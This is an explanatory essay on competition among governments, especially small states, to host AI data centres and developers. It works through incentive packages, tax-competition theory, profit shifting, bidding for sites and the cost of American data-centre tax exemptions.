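# Competition among governments to host powerful AI, and why small states may join it

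## What governments compete for and what a host gets

Companies that build advanced AI systems need very large numbers of specialised computers, and many governments want those computers on their own territory. To get them, governments offer tax relief, cheap electricity, land, capital and lighter rules. Everything a government offers one investor is together called an incentive package. A developer can usually choose among several countries, so each government has to watch what the others offer.

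A host state has an AI developer's computers, company or AI-run operations on its territory or under its law. Enabling AI capability is broader than hosting and means permitting others to build it or helping them with electricity, land, money or legal status. A state can do this without any servers inside its borders, for example by registering the company or financing a site abroad.

### What a developer needs

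The companies governments most want to host are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their main input is compute, which means both specialised chips and the computing work those chips do to train and run models. They also need electricity, land, capital, staff, and permission to build and operate.

Money and chips cross borders easily, unless the chip supplier's government stops the chips with export controls, which are rules on who abroad may receive a technology. Skilled staff can move too, though more slowly. Land can't move, electricity goes only as far as the transmission lines, and a permit is valid only where the government that issued it has authority. A government that wants to attract a developer therefore bargains mostly with electricity, land, permits and the taxes it is willing to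 give up.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates what a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre would be worth to its owner over its life in each of ten countries. In the United States, the estimate is about $10 billion. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, and losing the tax incentives that American states typically give by $338 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference, because chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost and their price hardly varies between countries. The time from project approval to the first running chips varies widely, from about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE is faster partly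 because its government can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first.

The three researchers conclude that tax incentives are secondary, but their numbers also suggest that a tax package of ordinary size could settle the choice between two countries that build equally fast. They put the UAE's lead over the United States at 3.5 percent of the data centre's value, and American state incentives come to roughly 3.4 percent. These figures are rough, because the model relies mainly on public data about an industry that keeps its costs private, and the waiting times leave out early planning and permitting.

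Heather West, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told its news outlet GZERO Media (2026) that developers can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. Inference, which means using a trained model to answer users' prompts, has to happen closer to the users because even small delays matter to them. So a remote island can in principle bid for training work, and a country beside a crowded market can bid for inference. Malaysia hosts inference for Singapore, where land and power are scarce.

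### Data centres, companies and permission

Governments compete most visibly for data centres. In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean country of 1.5 million people, signed memorandums of understanding with two American firms, Ernst and Young (for a 300 MW site) and Hummingbird AI Holdings (for a 150 MW site). Both agreements are at an early stage, and Hummingbird's covers "preliminary cooperation, due diligence and coordination", as the Associated Press reported in *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies that pave the way* (2026).

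A government may instead want the company itself, with its researchers, headquarters and legal seat. Microsoft remains an American company when it builds a data centre in Kenya. This matters because the countries that are home to the leading developers have the first claim on setting the rules, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue. Small states have competed for companies before, and GZERO Media notes that they used favourable tax policies to attract banks and offshore finance.

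Governments also compete by permitting what others restrict. Many American states let developers burn gas on site while they wait for a grid connection, and xAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee uses roughly 460 MW of gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without this option, American waiting times would be closer to German ones. Governments can also permit activities by the AI itself, as Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would. A jurisdiction that attracts an activity by permitting what others forbid or restrict is a regulatory haven, and it may need very little electricity to become one.

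### Having the servers without having control

International law can give more than one government jurisdiction over the same data centre. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own companies wherever they operate (the nationality principle). In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often these principles give jurisdiction to different governments. They collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and looked for the operator of each. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but those projects account for 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment is 56 percent. Projects run by host-country operators account for 11 percent of all the investment.

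These numbers are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. But more recent evidence on ownership suggests the same pattern. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that "sovereign AI" projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Nvidia uses the term for compute that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Companies, not governments, appear to own most of this compute.

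The location of the chips does not determine who uses them either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can reach many of these machines through the cloud. A developer can also train a model in one country and run it in another, so hosting the training site gives a government no control over the finished model. The host has no automatic claim on the profits. It can tax the business that the operator or developer does there, but a developer sells to customers around the world, and much of that income may fall outside the host's tax system.

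The host does have some power over the building. It can inspect the site, tax the operator, insist on local partners and require that certain data stay in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government negotiates more easily with a company that has already sunk capital into its jurisdiction than with one that serves it from abroad. Developers presumably know this and will want assurances before they build. Even so, Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of the AI supply chain, and that the others choose between "different forms of managed dependency".

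### What a host may gain and what it may bear

Governments hope hosting AI will bring tax revenue, jobs and investment. The tax revenue could matter more if AI shifts income from wages to company profits, because a country with no AI business would then lose part of its tax base without gaining any profits to tax. But hosting doesn't bring in this revenue if the government waived the tax to attract the site.

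Headline job and investment figures can overstate what a host gets from data centres. Trinidad and Tobago's government expects over 5,000 jobs from three agreements combined, but one of them concerns a steel plant, so it is unclear how many of the jobs would come from data centres. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. If IT equipment takes 70 to 80 percent of such a sum, a host without a chip industry would send $25 billion to $28 billion of it abroad. The remaining $7 billion to $10 billion would pay for construction, electrical systems and cooling, some of which the host would also have to import.

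Governments also hope for strategic benefits. Local firms and researchers may get better access to compute, though the host has to bargain for this because the chips usually belong to someone else. A state that can run defence-related models on its own soil is less exposed if a foreign provider cuts it off in a crisis. Hosting may also bring diplomatic influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and suggest that even a share below 10% would give leverage if the host could credibly take it offline. That looks hard for a small state, because switching off an American company's site would start a quarrel with both the company and the United States, and would discourage future investors.

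Hosting also brings several burdens. The two sites proposed for Trinidad and Tobago would together draw up to 450 MW, or 300 watts per person. The same amount per person in the United States would be about 100 gigawatts (GW). Trinidad and Tobago also has chronic water shortages, and large data centres can use a great deal of water. The activist Wayne Kublalsingh told the Associated Press that the government was presenting "something which looks like development, but which is not development".

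Dependence is another drawback. The hardware comes from foreign suppliers, and a model on a local server falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it. If an AI system fails or someone misuses it, part of the harm may fall on the host's own people. The site can also become a target. During the war with Iran in 2026, the Iranian military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the UAE. By one estimate, the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

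### How small is a small state?

A small state is one whose economy is small compared with the world economy and the projects it seeks. The $35 billion for the New Carlisle data centre is about 0.1 percent of what the United States produces in a year, but more than Trinidad and Tobago produces. A single foreign company's decision could therefore change a small state's whole economy, while no single data centre could do that to the United States.

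This measure doesn't depend on area or wealth per person, so the UAE counts as small even though it is rich. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios for Europe's future, lists 5 GW of announced sites in the UAE. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, those sites would cost about $160 billion, a large part of the country's annual output.

### Where the computing sites are

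Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute put into use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

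The largest sites are even more concentrated. The table gives Epoch AI's late-2026 figures for the power their IT equipment draws, and adds the largest site Epoch AI lists outside the United States.

| Site | Owner or operator | Place | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee, US | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana, US | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas, US | 824 |
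| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio, US | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia, US | 636 |
| Nusajaya | DayOne | Johor, Malaysia | 473 |

Nusajaya ranked fifth in the world in a slightly earlier edition of Epoch AI's list, before Prometheus entered the top five. China's sites are smaller than the country's size might suggest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The list is incomplete, and smaller sites in smaller countries are probably the easiest to miss. It covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, when it had 86 sites, and it now has 99.

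Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

The countries that host the largest AI sites may change. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites on Epoch's list. But projects are easier to announce than to build, and most of those six countries are not small. The record for power at a single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a site that would rank among the largest today may be only mid-sized by the time a slow host finishes it.

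### The claim to test

The worry is that competition among governments weakens taxes and rules, and that small states are the most likely to give in.

In its strong form, the worry is about a race to the bottom, in which governments lower taxes or standards in response to one another until all are worse off than if none had. Showing that this is happening takes more than a list of tax breaks, because the governments must be reacting to one another and all losing as a result. If developers care most about how soon they can switch on their chips, governments can instead compete by building better grids and clearing their queues, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend in place of subsidies and tax cuts. But a government can also save time by skipping a review that would have found a danger, and the two ways of saving time look much alike to a developer.

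A single project means far more to a small state, which gives it a reason to offer more. So far the largest sites have mostly gone to the United States, the world's biggest economy, where Texas alone has 15 of the 99 sites on Epoch's list and US states compete with tax incentives. But this is little evidence of which governments concede most, because a small country can offer large concessions and still lose the site to Texas.

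## Tax competition and why small countries gain by undercutting

Economists began building formal models of tax competition in the 1980s, when the usual example was an American town that kept its property tax low to attract a factory. The models show how a government that acts sensibly on its own can still set a tax too low, and why a small country has more reason to undercut than a large one. They describe the movement of money better than the placement of buildings, so they need some adjustment before they apply to data centres.

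### The standard model

Two of the earliest models of tax competition appeared in the same journal in 1986. Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, modelled local governments that compete for capital by holding down property taxes and public spending. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, modelled the same competition in a simpler economy, and most later work starts from their model.

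The model has many identical jurisdictions, which can represent towns or countries. Each has a fixed amount of land, and its residents own that land plus an equal share of a national stock of capital. The total stock is fixed, but capital can move anywhere at no cost. Each government provides services to its residents and pays for them mainly with a tax on the capital inside its borders.

Investors put their capital where it earns most after tax, so capital keeps moving until the after-tax return is the same everywhere. If one government raises its tax, some capital leaves its territory because it can now earn more elsewhere. The capital that stays still earns the same after-tax return as capital elsewhere, because one small jurisdiction can't change what investors get in the rest of the economy. The owners of capital therefore escape the tax, and residents pay it through lower income from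 their land or, in versions of the model where labour is the factor that can't move, through lower wages.

How much this costs them depends on the elasticity of the tax base, ε, which is the percentage by which the base shrinks when the tax rate rises by one percent of itself. If the government taxes a base K at rate t and raises the rate by a small amount Δt, the residents lose K × Δt. The treasury gains less than that, because it also loses the tax on the capital that left, and its net gain is K × Δt × (1 − ε). The cost to residents of one more unit of revenue is the first amount divided by the second:

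marginal cost of public funds = 1 / (1 − ε)

Suppose the base is 100, the rate is 20 percent and ε is 0.5. Raising the rate to 21 percent is a five percent increase, so the base shrinks by 2.5 percent, to 97.5. Revenue rises from 20 to about 20.5, while residents lose about 1. Each extra unit of public spending costs them about two units of income, so a government that cares about them will spend less than it would if capital did not move. If ε were zero, each extra unit would cost them exactly one. If ε were above one, raising the rate would reduce revenue.

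The capital that leaves adds to the tax revenue of the jurisdictions it moves to, an effect economists call a fiscal externality. Wilson's survey *Theories of Tax Competition* explains that each government ignores this benefit to the others because it answers only to its own residents. If all the jurisdictions raised their rates together, no capital would move. The owners of capital would bear the full tax through a lower after-tax return, and a unit of public spending would cost one unit again. Everyone would be better off, but no government gains by raising its rate first.

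Tax rates settle below the level that would suit all the jurisdictions but above zero, so the outcome is milder than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests. Rates stay above zero because a government with a very low rate loses little revenue when capital leaves. In the standard model, the rate settles lower as the number of identical jurisdictions rises, according to *Taxes in Cities* (Brülhart, Bucovetsky and Schmidheiny, 2014).

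The problem also depends on what else a government can tax. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that if governments could freely charge every resident a fixed sum, they would drop the tax on capital and provide the right amount of services. The less they can raise this way, the more they rely on taxing capital and the further services fall below that amount. A state that relies on wage and consumption taxes can therefore afford to tax data centres lightly, at least until AI shifts enough income from wages to profits to reduce the revenue from those taxes.

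The assumption that the total stock of capital is fixed looks crude, but it may fit AI better than most industries, at least over a few years. Chip factories take years to expand, so while chips are scarce, a tax cut in one country mostly changes where the chips go. Wilson notes that if saving responds to taxes, so the total isn't fixed, competition does less harm, but still some.

The simplest version leaves out the costs that capital imposes on its host. If the tax on a project only just covers the roads, water and other services it requires, the government gains nothing from attracting one more project and has no reason to undercut anyone. A line of work going back to the economist Charles Tiebout in 1956 suggests that competition pushes taxes towards exactly this level, and that this is efficient. To judge whether a low tax on a data centre is harmful, one would therefore have to know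 whether it covers what the site costs the public.

### When the countries differ in size

Brülhart and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of size. If output rises with capital in a particular (quadratic) way, the capital per resident in country *i* is

kᵢ = k̄ + β(t̄ − tᵢ)

where k̄ is the average capital per resident across all the countries, tᵢ is the country's own tax rate, t̄ is the population-weighted average rate and β measures how strongly capital responds to the difference. A country attracts capital to the extent that its rate is below the average, but its own rate is part of that average.

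If a country with 95 percent of the population raises its tax rate by one point, the average rate rises by 0.95 points, so the country is only 0.05 points further above the average. If the other country, with 5 percent, does the same, the average rises by only 0.05 points and the country is 0.95 points further above it. The same tax rise therefore drives out 19 times as much capital per resident from the small country. If ε is 0.02 for the large country when both have the same rate, it is 0.38 for the small one. A unit of revenue then costs residents 1.02 in the large country and 1.61 in the small one.

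The small country therefore ends up with the lower rate, as Sam Bucovetsky and Wilson each showed in 1991. Its firms use more capital per worker and pay higher wages, and its residents are better off than those of the large country. Wilson found that if the difference in size is big enough, tax competition makes the small country's residents better off than they would be without it, while the large country's residents lose.

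Large countries tend to do better than small ones in tariff wars, unlike in tax competition. Wilson's explanation is that a tariff hurts the trading partner, and a large country can do more damage because it has more influence on world prices. A tax on capital helps the neighbours by sending capital to them. The small country has the lower tax, so it receives more of this help than it gives.

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, model governments competing for shoppers who cross the border to pay less sales tax. The same tax cut attracts equally many shoppers to either country, but they are a larger share of the small country's tax base, so the small country again sets the lower rate. In this model, however, differences in size worsen the waste from competition and harm both countries. The small country would lose if both had to adopt any single rate between the two they chose,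 but both would gain from a minimum rate in that range. A minimum still lets the large country charge more, so the small one can keep some of its advantage.

These results come mostly from models with two countries. In *Sensitivity versus size*, Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025) show that with three or more competitors, a small jurisdiction can set a higher rate than a large one if few of its taxpayers are close to moving. The American county with the highest sales tax in its neighbourhood is also the most populous there in only 16 percent of cases. They extend the argument to capital, where what matters is how many firms are nearly indifferent between locations. *Tax and the City* models competition among cities and their hinterlands. In that model, large jurisdictions cut their capital taxes more than small ones as competition grows, and may end up with lower rates.

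Investors can also care more about what a government provides than about its tax rate. Brülhart and colleagues describe a model by Patrice Pieretti and Skerdilajda Zanaj in which governments spend on infrastructure that investors use. If capital is mobile enough, the smaller jurisdiction charges the higher tax and still attracts capital, because its infrastructure is better. The UAE is in a similar position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site more than losing a typical package of American state tax incentives, so a small country that can connect a site a year sooner could in principle charge more tax than its rivals.

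Large countries have the advantage of a large market. In a model by Andreas Haufler and Ian Wooton that Wilson describes, two countries compete for a single foreign company, and the larger one wins because the company saves on transport by producing where most of its customers are. In another model, with many companies, Haufler and Wooton found a range of trade costs in which closer economic integration makes the small country better off and the large one worse off. In AI, the delays users notice during inference act like a transport cost. Training has almost no such cost, so a large market should matter less when countries compete to host it.

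The evidence on size and tax rates is mixed. In the studies that Brülhart and colleagues collected, larger municipalities had higher taxes in the Netherlands and in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, but lower taxes in Sweden and the province of Milan. Municipalities differ from countries in many ways, though; for example, people can commute between them. Among countries, the best-known case that fits the theory is Ireland, which cut its main corporate tax rate from 32 to 12.5 percent between 1998 and 2003 and kept it there when other European governments pressed for an increase during the debt crisis.

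### A worked example

To see where the gain comes from, suppose a large country has a tax base of 100 that stays at any tax rate, a small country has one of 5, and another 20 can move between them. While both countries tax at 25 percent, the large country gets 19 of the mobile base and the small country gets 1. The small country then cuts its rate to 15 percent and draws all 20. The table gives the revenue in this case and three others.

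| Situation | Small country | Large country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tax everything at 25% | 1.50 | 29.75 | 31.25 |
| Small country cuts to 15% | 3.75 | 25.00 | 28.75 |
| Large country matches the cut | 0.90 | 17.85 | 18.75 |
| Large country offers 15% to the mobile base only | 0.90 | 27.85 | 28.75 |
| Both tax the mobile base at zero and the rest at 25% | 1.25 | 25.00 | 26.25 |

With the cut, the small country loses 0.6 on its existing base of 6 and collects 2.85 from the new arrivals. The large country could win back its 19 units by matching the cut, and would collect the same 2.85 from them, but it would lose 10 on the base that would have stayed anyway, so it does better to accept the loss. Together the two countries collect 2.5 less than before. Mobile taxpayers keep 2.0 of that, and the small country's immobile taxpayers, who also get the lower rate, keep the other 0.5.

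If the large country did match, the small one would collect only 0.9, less than it started with. The small country can keep the large one from matching without cutting its rate as low as 15 percent. The large country collects 25 by doing nothing, so undercutting would raise more only if it won the whole mobile base at a rate above 20.8 percent. The small country could therefore charge just under 20.8 percent, collect 5.2, and leave the large country no reason to respond.

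But the small country's advantage depends on the large country charging everyone the same rate. If the large country can offer 15 percent to mobile investors alone, it wins back its 2.85 without losing revenue from its other taxpayers. The small country can reply with its own special rate, and each can keep undercutting the other until mobile investors pay nothing. Both governments then collect less than at the start, which is a race to the bottom in the strict sense. An incentive package for one data centre is a special rate of this kind, and American states already give data centres tax breaks that their other businesses don't get. The small country's advantage is therefore probably weaker in competition for data centres than in competition over general corporate tax rates.

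### Whether clusters can bear higher taxes

Many firms gain from being near each other because they share suppliers and skilled workers and learn from one another. The standard model omits these gains, since each firm in it chooses its location without regard to the others. In 2004, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman modeled how these gains affect tax competition. Their model is one of a group that Brülhart and colleagues survey.

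When an industry has clustered in one country, a firm that leaves alone loses the benefits of the cluster, so it will stay as long as the extra tax is smaller than those benefits. If the cluster adds 8 percent to a firm's profits, the host can take most of that gain in extra tax without losing any firms. Economists call this taxable benefit an agglomeration rent. A poorer country outside the cluster gains nothing from a modest tax cut, because no single firm will move in response.

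The same forces can make competition fiercer when no cluster exists yet. A small tax difference may then decide where the first firms go, and others follow them until one country has the whole industry. Brülhart and colleagues therefore conclude that agglomeration can weaken or intensify tax competition, depending on the starting point.

Studies have found both effects. Brülhart, Mario Jametti and Schmidheiny found that higher corporate taxes deterred new firms from Swiss municipalities on average, but firms in the fifth of industries that cluster most were less than half as responsive to tax differences as those in the fifth that cluster least. In Catalonia, Jordi Jofre-Monseny and Albert Solé-Ollé found that clustering generally made firms more sensitive to taxes. It made them less sensitive, as in Switzerland, only in the central municipalities of cities with one dominant centre. A study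 of British regional grants found that subsidies worked better in areas that already had firms from the same industry, so it may be cheaper to attract a plant to an existing cluster than elsewhere.

All of this concerns ordinary firms, so one can only guess how far it applies to AI. AI developers seem to fit Baldwin and Krugman's model fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, where researchers can change employers without moving and investors are nearby. To lure such a company away, a small state would have to make up for the loss of these advantages, and a tax rate a few points lower probably wouldn't be enough.

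The agglomeration argument applies less well to data centres. A training site needs electricity, chips and a fast data connection, and it gains little from being near another training site, which may even compete with it for power. Texas has many large sites, but cheap energy and quick permits could explain this without any benefit from clustering. Nearby sites can share transmission lines and experienced builders, but the savings are modest compared with the price of the chips. The host of a data centre therefore probably has little agglomeration rent to tax, and a small state has less to overcome when it bids for one.

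Governments may still hope that a first data centre will draw others, and then companies and researchers, and this hope can justify a loss on the first site. But if a dozen governments have the same hope, they will together give up far more than one cluster is worth, and most of them will never get it.

### Falling tax rates and shifted profits

Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman report in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2018) that the global average statutory corporate tax rate fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018. Kern, in *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax*, blames tax competition for the fall and estimates that this competition costs governments hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Kern gives Microsoft's choice of data centre sites as an example of the decisions countries cut taxes to influence.

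The fall in rates fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Governments may also have cut rates because they came to believe that high corporate taxes hold back growth, a reason that would apply even without rivals. Despite the lower rates, corporate tax in the rich countries of the OECD still brings in at least as large a share of national income as it did in the early 1980s, partly because governments removed deductions when they lowered rates and partly because corporate profits grew. Revenue might have risen much more without competition, but nobody can observe that directly.

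Companies also avoid high tax rates by moving their reported profits. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals shift close to 40 percent of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens, and they put the share at 36 percent in the version they published in 2023. They compared the profits that foreign-owned and local firms in each country report per dollar of wages. The ratios are similar in most countries, but in havens such as Ireland and Luxembourg the ratio for foreign-owned firms is many times higher. The economists treated the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere, then used data on interest, royalties and other payments between countries to estimate where it came from.

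Their results also support the prediction about small countries. Several small havens collect more corporate tax as a share of national income than large countries with much higher rates. The economist Johannesen cites the study as part of a "dismal diagnosis" of the global corporate tax system, in which companies book profits in havens and governments respond by cutting their own rates.

Economists disagree about how much profit is shifted. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued in 2020 that American statistics count some foreign profits twice. When one subsidiary owns another, the same income can appear in the accounts of both, and because holding companies tend to be in havens, this double counting inflates the havens' share. After correcting for it, they found that profit shifting cost the United States far less revenue than earlier studies had claimed. The objection applies most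 to estimates that rely on American data, and Tørsløv and colleagues also use statistics from many other countries.

AI may worsen another weakness in their method. They assume that foreign-owned firms would be about as profitable, per dollar of wages, as local ones if they shifted no profits. But a data centre has billions of dollars of equipment and few employees, so it can report very high profits per dollar of wages without any profit shifting. In a small country with one large site, researchers would need more detailed accounts to tell real profits from shifted ones.

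### Paper profits and data centres

In *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, Keen and Konrad distinguish between moving productive capital and shifting paper profits. To shift profits, a company changes which of its subsidiaries owns a patent or brand and what the others pay to use it. This takes lawyers and accountants but almost none of a tax haven's land or electricity. A small country can therefore take in foreign profits many times the size of its own economy, and the revenue from even a very low tax on them is nearly all gain.

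Before building a data centre, a developer can choose among many countries, and a modest tax difference may decide where it builds. Once the site is running, the developer can't move the building, the cooling or the grid connection. It can move the chips if export controls allow it, but only by shutting down a very expensive machine. The tax base is therefore very elastic before construction and hardly elastic for some years afterwards, which gives developers a reason to want assurances before they build. The host's bargaining position weakens again when the chips need replacing or the developer plans an expansion.

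Physical limits also change the result of the worked example. The small country gained by taking in 19 more units of mobile base, more than three times its entire previous tax base. If its grid has room for only 5 of the 20 mobile units, its revenue after the cut is 15 percent of 10, or 1.5, the same as before. The gain of 2.25 also disappears if each of the 19 new units costs the state about 0.12 in water, roads and grid upgrades. Given how much power the sites proposed for Trinidad and Tobago would draw, either limit is a realistic possibility for a small state.

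Profits from AI can move almost as easily as income from a patent, because they come largely from software that a company can own through a subsidiary in one country and run on servers in another. The 15 percent global minimum tax would limit what the company saves by moving them. A small state could end up with the servers and little of the profit, or with the profit and no servers. The models of undercutting fit competition for profits much better than competition for servers.

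## Bidding for data centres and AI companies

A developer planning a large site usually draws up a shortlist of places and asks each government what it would offer. Economists often treat this as an English auction, the kind used to sell paintings, in which bids rise until only one bidder is left. The governments bid incentive packages for the right to host the site.

### How the runner-up sets the price

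Suppose a new AI campus would be worth $900 million to state A, $700 million to state B and $400 million to state C, counting the revenue, wages and other benefits each expects. Suppose also that the developer would earn the same profit in all three. C drops out when the bids reach $400 million and B when they reach $700 million. A wins by offering just over $700 million and keeps about $200 million of the benefit. A would pay the same if the campus were worth $2 billion to it, because it only has to outbid B.

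If A also has cheap electricity, it can win with a smaller offer:

winning offer = the most the runner-up would pay − the extra profit the developer makes at the winner's site

If A's electricity saves the developer $300 million over the life of the campus, A has to offer only a little over $400 million and keeps about $500 million.

A natural advantage can also change who wins. Suppose C has the cheap electricity instead, and it saves the developer $600 million. C's best offer is then worth $1 billion to the developer, more than the $900 million A could pay. C wins by offering just over $300 million and keeps about $100 million, although the campus is worth less to C than to either rival. A small state with plenty of cheap power could win this way.

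When the bidders are nearly identical, the developer receives almost all of the project's value to the winning government. If three sites are equally good and hosting the project is worth $700 million, $695 million and $690 million to their governments, the winner pays just over $695 million and keeps about $5 million. Data centre sites may often be this similar, since many places have flat land and a fast data connection. The exception is a site that can supply power much sooner than the others.

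The auction's one merit is that the project goes where its combined value to the host and the developer is highest. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the developer's owners. In the United States many of those owners are American, but when a small state subsidises a foreign developer, most of the money leaves the country.

### The winner's curse

The example so far assumes that each state knows what the campus is worth to it. If A's estimate of $900 million was too high and the true value is $600 million, A has paid about $700 million and loses about $100 million, so it would have done better to let B win.

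Auctions tend to favour bidders who make this mistake, because the highest estimate wins and is often too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose a campus is worth $600 million to any state that gets it, but none of them knows this. If three states estimate $500 million, $600 million and $700 million and bid up to their estimates, the state with the highest estimate wins at just over $600 million and roughly breaks even. With five states, whose estimates run from $400 million to $800 million in steps of $100 million, the winner pays just over $700 million and loses about $100 million. Because the second-highest estimate sets the price, at least two bidders must overestimate the value to produce a loss, which becomes more likely with more bidders.

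A careful government would therefore stop bidding before it reaches its own estimate of the project's value, especially if it has many rivals. Politicians may instead bid above that estimate, because they get credit when a project is announced and the costs come later. American governors who can stand for re-election will pay about 20 percent more for an average factory than governors who have reached their term limit, according to the economist Cailin Slattery's slides for *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving*.

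A mistake also does more harm to a small state, since $700 million is more than 2 percent of what Trinidad and Tobago produces in a year.

### Evidence from bidding for factories

To measure what a host gains, researchers need to know what would have happened without the project. Firms choose places that are already growing faster, so comparing winners with average places doesn't work. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, instead compared winners with the places that nearly won. They found these places in "Million Dollar Plants", a feature in the corporate property magazine Site Selection, which named the county that won each large American factory and the one or two runners-up.

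In the seven years before a factory opened, productivity at existing factories followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were 12 percent more productive than those in the losing ones. They produced about $430 million more with the same labour, equipment and materials. Wages rose too, so profits grew less than productivity.

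The results varied widely between counties, and some lost overall. The three economists point out that bidding can be useful when results vary, because it may send each factory to the county where it does the most good. If every county gained equally, the bidding would only transfer the gain to the firm.

The benefits were largest for existing factories that hired from the same pool of workers as the new factory or used similar technology. A data centre employs few people, and its technology is of little use to nearby factories. The 12 percent figure is therefore probably far too high for data centres, though they may bring other benefits.

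*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) applies the auction model to American subsidies. Slattery collected about 400 deals that states made with firms between 2002 and 2017, and identified the runner-up where she could. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, or about $107,000 per promised job. In the model, the winning state pays just enough to make its offer worth as much to the firm as the runner-up's. If two similar factories had the same runner-up but one winning state paid more, the difference shows how much less attractive that state was to the firm than the other winner, before any subsidy.

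Slattery could therefore estimate the dollar value of a state's advantages. According to her summary for the website Microeconomic Insights, a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point has to offer an average manufacturer $11 million more. A state where the share of residents with a college degree is six percentage points higher can offer a high-tech manufacturer $36 million less.

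She then estimated what would happen if states couldn't offer these subsidies. About half the firms would choose a different place, and the combined benefit to states and firms would fall by about 4 percent. Competition therefore creates some value, but the firms get all of it. Over the whole period, states paid firms $40 billion for $13 billion of gains, so as a group they would have been better off with a ban.

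The 4 percent estimate is fragile. An earlier draft of the paper put the gain from competition at 30 percent, and the published estimate falls to about 1 percent when it includes what firms pay consultants to choose sites. Slattery also finds that the winner's curse can eliminate the gain if states even slightly overestimate what a firm is worth.

Even so, a ban would be hard to agree on. Many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the firms they had attracted, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain more. Slattery also found that firms rarely consider the places that are struggling most. Whatever a poor country offers, it can't win if it isn't on a developer's shortlist.

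### What American tax exemptions cost

American states rely mainly on sales tax exemptions to attract data centres. Unlike a bid, which has a set price, an exemption is open to every company that qualifies, so its cost depends on how many companies come and how much they buy. The minimum investment ranges from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). Virginia requires $150 million and 50 jobs that pay more than 150 percent of the local average wage.

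The exemption also keeps costing money after a site opens, because some AI equipment lasts only about three years. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, estimates that equipment for a $5 billion data centre could easily cost more than $1 billion a year. At Virginia's 5.3 percent sales tax, the exemption on $1 billion of purchases is worth $53 million a year.

The states badly underestimated these costs:

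| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Up to $1.54 million a year (2008 forecast) | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million (2023 forecast for 2025) | More than $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | $327 million (May 2025 forecast for fiscal 2026) | $2.5 billion (revised forecast for fiscal 2026) |
| Ohio | $555 million in 2024 | $1.6 billion in 2025 |

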